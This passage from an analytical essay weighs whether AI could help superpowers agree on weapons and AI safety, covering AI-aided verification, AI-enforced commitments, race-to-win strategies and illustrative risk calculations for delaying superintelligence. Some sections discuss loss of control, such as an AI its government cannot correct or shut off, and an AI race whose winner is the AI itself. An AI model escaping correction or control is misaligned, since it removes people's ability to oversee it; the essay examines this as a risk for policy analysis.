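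At the event, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help members fill in their reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said only that AI could eventually "possibly support" verification, and his closing call for new thinking on verification did not mention AI, according to The Trench. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) found that members had held only exploratory discussions of AI verification by March 2026. CBW Events' daily reports on the August session describe arguments about verification but no American proposal on AI.

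Better software would not have made the plan work. Peaceful and forbidden research often look the same, and much of the data an AI might search, such as scientific preprints and genetic databases, is incomplete and easy to misread. Smith and colleagues observe that the convention also has no body to receive an AI-generated accusation, hear the accused state's reply and decide what to do. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* makes the more basic point that AI cannot create a verification regime the members have not agreed to.

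### Where AI already helps inspectors

AI has been more useful where states had already accepted inspections. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, uses cameras to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from civilian plants, and its staff used to review the footage by hand. The Joint Research Centre, the EU body that developed a new AI tool for this work, reports in *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) that the tool cuts the number of events staff have to review by 98% without missing anything important. Euratom was introducing the tool in May 2026.

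The International Atomic Energy Agency was exploring similar uses in its own inspections in early 2025, according to its *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025). The organisation that monitors nuclear tests has worked on machine-learning software to pick out possible explosions from seismic and other signals (Miljanovic Tamarit, *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, 2023).

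In the Euratom case, AI makes an agreed inspection cheaper. The countries had already accepted the cameras before AI was used, and they are partners in the same union. This is weak evidence that AI could lead the United States and China to accept cameras, but cheaper inspections remove one reason for refusing them.

AI could also help with paperwork. Of the biological convention's 189 members, only 60 have submitted the voluntary annual report every year since 2020, and 35 had never submitted one by mid-2025. Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps mostly to a lack of staff and continuity, and less to political resistance. Software that gathered the information from several ministries and drafted the form could help understaffed governments, but it would not make a state disclose something it wanted to hide.

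### What weaker AI would have to do, and by when

To help with an AI agreement, existing AI systems would have to do harder work than sorting video. They could help engineers design chips whose computations can be verified without exposing the owner's data, look for weaknesses in those designs, and search for undeclared data centres. This help would have to come before AI can do most of the work of AI research, because after that, Scher and colleagues warned, limits on training would no longer be enough.

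Negotiation and installation use up much of the time before then. Suppose that point is four years away, governments need two years to negotiate, and installing the equipment takes another year. That leaves one year for AI to help produce a working inspection method. Two years of negotiation would be fast, since the superpowers took seven years to negotiate their treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

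Racing does not relax this schedule, because it brings the deadline closer as well as bringing better tools sooner. Carlsmith similarly argues that even if AI systems do nearly all safety research, the result still depends on how long they have. A government that wanted AI's help with an agreement would do better to use today's systems for verification than to hurry towards stronger ones. Carlsmith calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes", and it does not commit anyone to slowing down.

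### Promises that a government cannot break

Even with good inspections, two governments may fail to reach an agreement because one expects the other to break it later. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let states make binding commitments. In the prisoner's dilemma over building nuclear weapons, each state gains 1 point by building, whatever the other does. If both gave a machine the power to take more than 1 point from any state that built them, each would do better not to build.

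A promise enforced by an AI is binding only if the government that made it cannot switch the AI off. But a powerful AI that its own government cannot correct is very close to a loss of control, so the AI would have to be safe before anyone turned it on. This use of AI is circular because it requires the safe AI that the agreement is meant to produce. A government could also use such an AI to make a threat it could not withdraw, and Rendall and colleagues expect binding commitments to help coercion as well as cooperation.

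Simpler devices could enforce more limited promises without advanced AI. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone renews a digital licence, and two governments could agree that both must approve each renewal. This would be much weaker than a perfect commitment because either government could still withdraw, but the one that did would lose the use of those chips unless it could defeat the lock.

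### An AI that governs or advises

Macias hoped AI would do more than inspect. In his 2023 essay, he described a superhuman AI that would foresee more than any politician and have no national interest of its own. Countries that followed its guidance would gain a decisive advantage, and the AI's success would give it enormous legitimacy.

Macias cites Isaac Asimov's 1950 story *The Evitable Conflict*, in which machines run the world economy. At the end, a robot psychologist realizes that the machines have taken charge of humanity's future and that nobody can stop them or tell where they are going. She is delighted, because Asimov's machines cannot harm humanity, a property nobody knows how to give a real AI.

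A real AI adviser might not be impartial. Rendall and colleagues expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests, so Washington and Beijing would probably each have their own adviser. Even wise advice would not always lead them to agree. In a prisoner's dilemma, a perfectly intelligent adviser loyal to one state would tell it to build. The adviser could help more in a stag hunt, where fear is the main problem, if it could show its government that the rival really meant to hold back.

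Governments would also need a reason to follow an AI's advice. They could test it on trade forecasts, which can soon be checked, but its advice on giving up nuclear weapons might take decades to prove right or wrong. If the AI were much cleverer than the officials reading its advice, they could not tell a good plan from a persuasive bad one. They would already have to know that the AI was safe, which is the problem the agreement was meant to help solve.

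Today's systems can still help negotiators by drafting text or predicting how a rival will react. Rendall and colleagues note that AI may be less prone than people to emotion and misperception. But they also cite the strategist Kenneth Payne's warning that, in the Cuban missile crisis, an AI that assumed its opponents were rational might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

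### One winner imposes the limits

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner says he thinks the loser of an AI race would sign a safety treaty, though he dismisses one between evenly matched rivals. He proposes that the United States and its allies get so far ahead that China can see it will lose. The United States would then offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in other countries' affairs if those countries accepted rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

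To end the nuclear danger, the winner of the AI race would have to disarm the other nuclear powers or make them disarm. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even a superintelligence could defeat every measure a state might take to protect its arsenal. If Fearon is right, Russia and China could refuse to disarm, and the danger would remain after the race was won. If he is wrong, both have a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. The race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

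Aschenbrenner wants to make the offer early enough to prevent a last-minute attack. China would then have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that would soon be able to break it without fear of punishment. The promise becomes less credible the stronger the winner expects to be. An AI system that enforced the promise would already have to be safe.

If the United States did win, no other state could restrain it, and its own citizens might struggle to do so. Governments today depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate, but a government with a superintelligence would need them much less. Unchecked power is also an objection to the most ambitious treaties. Carlsmith is not sure that a world authority created to restrain AI would be desirable if it had a monopoly on force, even if it greatly reduced the danger from AI.

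The winning system would also have to be safe before it imposed limits, because they would protect people only from later superintelligences. It would need access to communications and perhaps weapons to police laboratories worldwide, so a hidden flaw could be disastrous. A developer that had just won a close race would have had little time to look for one.

### Biological risk before superintelligence

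The danger of biological weapons seems to be the best reason to hurry AI development, since states cannot verify the ban on them. Some opponents of hurrying argued in 2026 that AI will increase this danger before reducing it, because it speeds up biology as a whole. Nobody yet understands biology well enough to build a germ that would kill everyone. If AI advanced biology that far, human scientists could use the new knowledge to design the germ even if the AI refused to help.

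If AI compressed a century of progress into ten years, a weapon that would have become possible in 2126 would be possible in 2036, and governments would have far less time to notice the danger and respond. On this view, the risk disappears only when AI is strong enough to control dangerous research everywhere, so the world faces either a long period of raised biological risk or a rush to superintelligence with little time to make it safe.

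The figures below are invented to illustrate the choice. They are based on the assumptions that the two dangers are independent and that a longer interval leaves more time for safety work.

| Length of the interval | Chance of losing control of AI | Total risk if biological risk is 1% a year | Total risk if defences cut it to 0.2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| 10 years | 15% | 23% | 17% |
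| 20 years | 12% | 28% | 15% |

At 1% a year, ten years is the best of the three. With good defences, twenty years is slightly better, because waiting adds less risk. Rushing is the worst choice in both columns, though it would not be if the biological risk were high enough or the extra time barely improved safety.

The argument goes too far in treating the balance between attack and defence as irrelevant. It rests on the fact that the risk rises from zero as soon as the weapon becomes possible, whatever the balance, but how far the risk rises depends on whether an attacker can obtain the materials and whether the germ can spread. A longer interval can also be worth accepting even if some risk remains.

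AI-aided defence is therefore the best reply to the claim that only total control would work. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out an American programme that covers screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks, tracing attacks to their source and recovering from them. AI could help with several of these tasks, such as by spotting an unfamiliar germ in sewage or speeding up vaccine design. Good masks and clean indoor air would help even before anyone had identified the germ.

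The United States has begun some of this work. The Trump administration is reviving biosecurity programmes because of fears that AI could enable attacks, years after cutting the departments responsible, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. The Department of Homeland Security offered up to $999,990 in prizes for AI that identifies biological threats in environmental data, with entries due in October 2026, according to the Pandora Report's *25 Years After 9/11* (2026).

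Defence also takes time. An AI might design a vaccine in days, but trials and manufacturing take months, and fitting air filters in schools and offices takes years. An attacker needs to succeed only once. But a country can start now, with the AI it has and without a rival's consent, and each improvement in its defences makes it safer to wait for superintelligence. Masks and vaccines don't protect against nuclear weapons, so anyone who accepts this reply has to argue for hurrying mainly because of the nuclear danger.

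## How much does the objection prove if pessimism is a matter of degree?

The consistency objection applies to anyone who is sure that states cannot agree on weapons and equally sure that they can agree on AI. Few people are sure of either. A defender of the technological-exit argument could consistently give arms control a one in ten chance and an agreement on AI safety a one in three chance.

Let *p* be the chance that rivals reach a working agreement on nuclear and biological weapons, and *q* the chance that they reach one on AI safety. To be consistent, someone who lowers *p* because the great powers distrust each other, or because they let New START lapse, must lower *q* too. But *p* and *q* can still differ, because some evidence bears on only one of them, such as the fact that each side gives up little by adopting safety standards.

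### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Superintelligence has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if rivals agree on safety and a 20% chance if they don't. If it goes well, it removes every other danger. If nobody builds it, the other dangers add up to a 3% risk with an agreement on weapons and 10% without one. In percentage points, the total risk is then:

- with AI: 2*q* + 20(1 − *q*), which is 20 − 18*q*
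- without AI: 3*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which is 10 − 7*p*.

The AI route is safer when *q* is greater than (10 + 7*p*)/18. If *p* and *q* are equal, both have to exceed about 91%. Nobody that hopeful about arms control would need the exit argument. If *p* is only 10%, *q* has to exceed about 59%. Even if arms control has no chance, an agreement on AI has to be more likely than not.

A chance of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 59% means odds of roughly 3 to 2. Whatever makes agreement easier on AI than on weapons would therefore have to multiply the odds by about 13. A very modest agreement on AI might be that much easier to reach, but it would do less good. If it lowered the risk only from 20% to 12%, the AI route would be more dangerous whatever the values of *p* and *q*.

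The result depends heavily on the 20%:

| Risk from AI without an agreement | *q* must exceed, if *p* = *q* | *q* must exceed, if *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 97% | 81% |
| 20% | 91% | 59% |
| 12% | 67% | 27% |
| 8% | AI is safer at every *q* | AI is safer at every *q* |

In the bottom row, a complete pessimist can favour AI without contradiction, because an uncoordinated race carries an 8% risk and uncontrolled weapons carry 10%. In the 20% row, the same pessimist faces twice as much risk from the race as from the weapons.

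Pessimism also affects the two routes unequally. In the 20% row, lowering both *p* and *q* by ten points adds 1.8 points of risk to the AI route and 0.7 to the other. In the 8% row it adds 0.6 and 0.7, so the same pessimism slightly favours the AI route. The objection therefore has force only if racing makes AI much more dangerous. With Carlsmith's figures of 50% and 10%, from his example of two countries, the AI route would never be the safer one.

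The example favors AI in one respect, because it assumes that a successful superintelligence immediately ends all other danger. Carlsmith expects the years after its creation could still be dangerous.

### The price of waiting

In the example, the only choices are to build superintelligence or never build it. Governments and companies can also build it later, though something else might destroy civilisation while they wait.

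Carlsmith puts that risk at about 0.1% a year, or 10% a century, rounding up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6% a century in *The Precipice* (2020). Even if safe superintelligence would remove the whole 0.1%, another year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

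If waiting would lower AI risk from 20% to 2%, but carried a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe from other causes each year, the wait could last about 200 years before it did more harm than good. At the 0.5% a year that Macias assumed for nuclear war, it could last about 40 years, even if every nuclear war were an existential catastrophe.

Macias's figure is on the high side. According to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a study asked more than 150 nuclear experts and "superforecasters" (people who have been unusually good at predicting events) how likely a nuclear catastrophe was to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the superforecasters said 1%, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year over two decades. Macias was counting any nuclear war, including smaller ones, so the estimates are not strictly comparable. But even a war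 that killed 10 million people would be far from ending humanity.

The small risk that each year of waiting adds also limits how much caution is justified. Carlsmith criticises people who would halt AI over a risk of 1% or less, or keep a halt in place until somebody can prove AI is safe. If such a proof took 50 years and removed a remaining 2% risk from AI, the wait would add almost 5% risk from other causes. That yearly risk may also rise, for instance because of AI-assisted biological weapons. At 1% a year, a delay would have to lower the risk from AI ten times as fast to be worthwhile.

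### An estimate from 2022

McAleese did a similar calculation in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, published in August 2022. He guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower that risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, eliminating the risk would take about 50 years. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 50% chance at the time that AGI would arrive by 2041. By his estimate, a superintelligence built in 2041 would still carry a risk of about 31%.

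To estimate how much risk a delay adds, McAleese separated two kinds of danger. State risks, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, build up while the world stays vulnerable to them. Step risks come all at once, when somebody makes a dangerous new technology. Using Ord's figures, McAleese found that state risks add only about 0.003% a year, roughly 300 times less than the risk an extra year of safety research would remove. If state risks were the only other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years.

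Step risks from technologies other than AI are much larger. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers and 1 in 50 for other man-made risks. Together they come to about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. These risks are the strongest argument for building AI early, since a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from them. But hurrying leaves less time to make the AI safe, and McAleese thought this could cancel the benefit. He preferred to slow all dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but admitted that this might need more coordination than the world can manage.

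Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century. If that is roughly right, the nuclear danger cannot justify accepting much existential risk from AI. The exit argument would then have to rest mainly on biological risk, which better defences could reduce. A defender of the argument who shares Macias's doubts about recovery from a nuclear war would need to explain why Ord's figure is far too low.

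### Counting only people now alive

Waiting looks much more expensive in Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence. Because Bostrom leaves future generations out, a year's delay costs the lives of everyone who dies that year and might have been saved. He assumes a constant yearly death rate *m*₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%, which matches an average of 40 years left to live. After a successful launch the rate falls to *m*₁, or 1/1,400. If the risk from AI starts at *P* and shrinks at a steady rate *r*, the best delay in Bostrom's basic model is:

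(1/*r*) × ln[*P*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The table applies this formula to a starting risk of 20%, with three different prices for waiting. Each column shows how much of the remaining risk a year of safety work removes.

| Price of a year's delay | 1% of the remaining risk | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
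| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | Launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 0.75% (share of people who die each year) | Launch at once | 11 years | 4.4 years |
| 0.1% (Carlsmith's existential risk) | 79 years | 29 years | 7 years |

The bottom row measures humanity's chance of survival instead of years of life, and assumes no further risk after a successful launch. The choice of what to count matters more than anything else in the table. At 10% a year, the best delay is 8 months in Bostrom's calculation, which counts people now alive, and 29 years if the aim is humanity's survival.

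The top two rows differ because people do not die at a constant rate. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Carlsmith uses this lower rate and suspects that Bostrom's is too high. For a delay of a few years, 0.75% is more accurate, though the rate for people now alive will rise as they age.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom for leaving out the interests of people not yet born, and also part of what existing people want, since many of them care about future generations. Haggstrom expects that an average person, offered a 1,000-year life in exchange for some chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, would not accept even a 1% chance. He also thinks that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom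 does not discuss consent.

Bostrom answered similar criticism by saying that he would not defend this standpoint as the correct one, all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, and that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. He had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside and says he may never do it.

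In a footnote, Bostrom allows his model's probability of doom to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. With a break-even point of about 97%, the model would then justify a plan that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest very long lives. Almost everybody would reject that plan, which suggests that adding up years of life misses something important.

A failure to coordinate would hurt Bostrom's plan, even though his case does not rest on pessimism about weapons. In a more detailed version of the model, he assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can test the real system. The best policy is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. A developer in a close race could not pause that way without an agreement or a lead.

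### "Somebody will build it anyway"

A defender of the exit argument can accept the pessimism about AI and use it to argue for racing. On this view, if nobody can coordinate, somebody will build superintelligence whatever we do, so it had better be us. The online essay *What if we just didn't build AGI?* argues against this fatalism, which it attributes to the trillions of dollars that companies hope to earn and to governments' fear that the other side will get there first.

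This argument differs from the exit argument, which compares a world with superintelligence to a world without it. If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, a world without it is not an option. The weapons then don't affect the choice, because a safe superintelligence could remove the danger they pose, whoever built it.

If every state destroyed its nuclear and biological weapons, the exit argument would lose its purpose, but the case for building AI before a rival does would be as strong as it is today. So a person who falls back on "better us than them" has given up the claim that the danger from weapons justifies the risk from AI. They are now claiming that we are the least bad builder, and they have to show that our developers are more careful than the rival's and would probably win, and that our joining the race does not make everyone less careful.

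Saying that the rival will build superintelligence "anyway" also involves a probability. In another invented example, racing gives us a 20% risk of catastrophe. If we hold back, the risk is 24% if the rival builds superintelligence alone, and 10% from the other dangers if nobody builds it. Racing is then safer only if the rival is more than about 71% likely to go ahead. If the rival took more care because it had nobody to beat, and its risk fell to 20% or less, racing would not be safer however likely the rival was to go ahead. A 2023 essay in Time magazine made the related point that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the losing move.

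Carlsmith also thinks no one can safely ignore the possibility that an authoritarian state would use superintelligence to rule permanently. Someone who fears that almost as much as extinction has a reason to race even if racing makes extinction more likely. But Carlsmith also lists reasons for a developer to drop out of a race that will continue without it. The developer may refuse to be the one who destroys humanity, want to relieve some of the pressure on the others, or want to act as it hopes everyone in its position would.

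Even if somebody is bound to build superintelligence eventually, it does not follow that anyone should hurry. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers accept that people cannot stop superintelligence, but think people can slow it until the world is ready. If other existential risks total 0.1% a year, the ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk, so it would reduce total existential risk if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that.

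### The same pessimism about a pause

People who raise the consistency objection often want a treaty to pause AI. Their opponents can use the objection against them, because rivals who cannot agree on safety standards are even less likely to agree on a halt.

Friedman argues against the ten-year delay in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He says the United States and China might both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees the most advanced research, who inspects sites linked to the military and who benefits after the slowdown. The plan would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, but Washington would find those concessions the hardest to accept.

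The objection is a fair criticism of anyone who dismisses arms control and then relies on a pause. It lowers the expected value of working for a treaty, but a small chance of success can still justify the attempt. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a pause that held would cut the risk from AI from 20% to 5%. If a failed attempt did no harm, even a 5% chance of success would lower the total risk by 0.75 percentage points. Carlsmith adds that the case for extra effort depends on how much it improves the odds, compared with what the same effort could achieve elsewhere, for instance in safety research.

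But failed attempts can do harm, and Bostrom describes several ways. A pause might push the work into secret programmes or towards the least cooperative states. An exemption for national security could move the work from companies to armies. If computers and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively when the pause ended. And if people called for a pause and no catastrophe followed, governments might take the next warning less seriously. If a broken pause raised the risk from 20% to 22%, the pause in the example would need more than a 12% chance of holding to be worth attempting.

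Pessimism about a treaty counts against a plan to race and then agree on safety as much as against a plan to pause, so the choice is between steps a country or company can take alone, and pessimism doesn't settle that choice. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for whoever is ahead to use up their lead on precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up and is unlikely to turn into a permanent ban. A government moratorium could last longer, but with a greater risk of bureaucracy, of military development under an exemption, or of a ban that nobody lifts.

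The chance of agreement also depends on how much each side has to give up. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level when dangerous systems came within reach, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres stood idle. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could enforce limits on computing power for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades, because nobody can reliably stop secret work on algorithms. He expects the first few years to be the most valuable for safety research. If a year of that research cut a 20% risk by a tenth, a one-year pause would gain two percentage points and lose about a tenth of one. A government could therefore have good reason to propose a short treaty even if it thought a long one hopeless.
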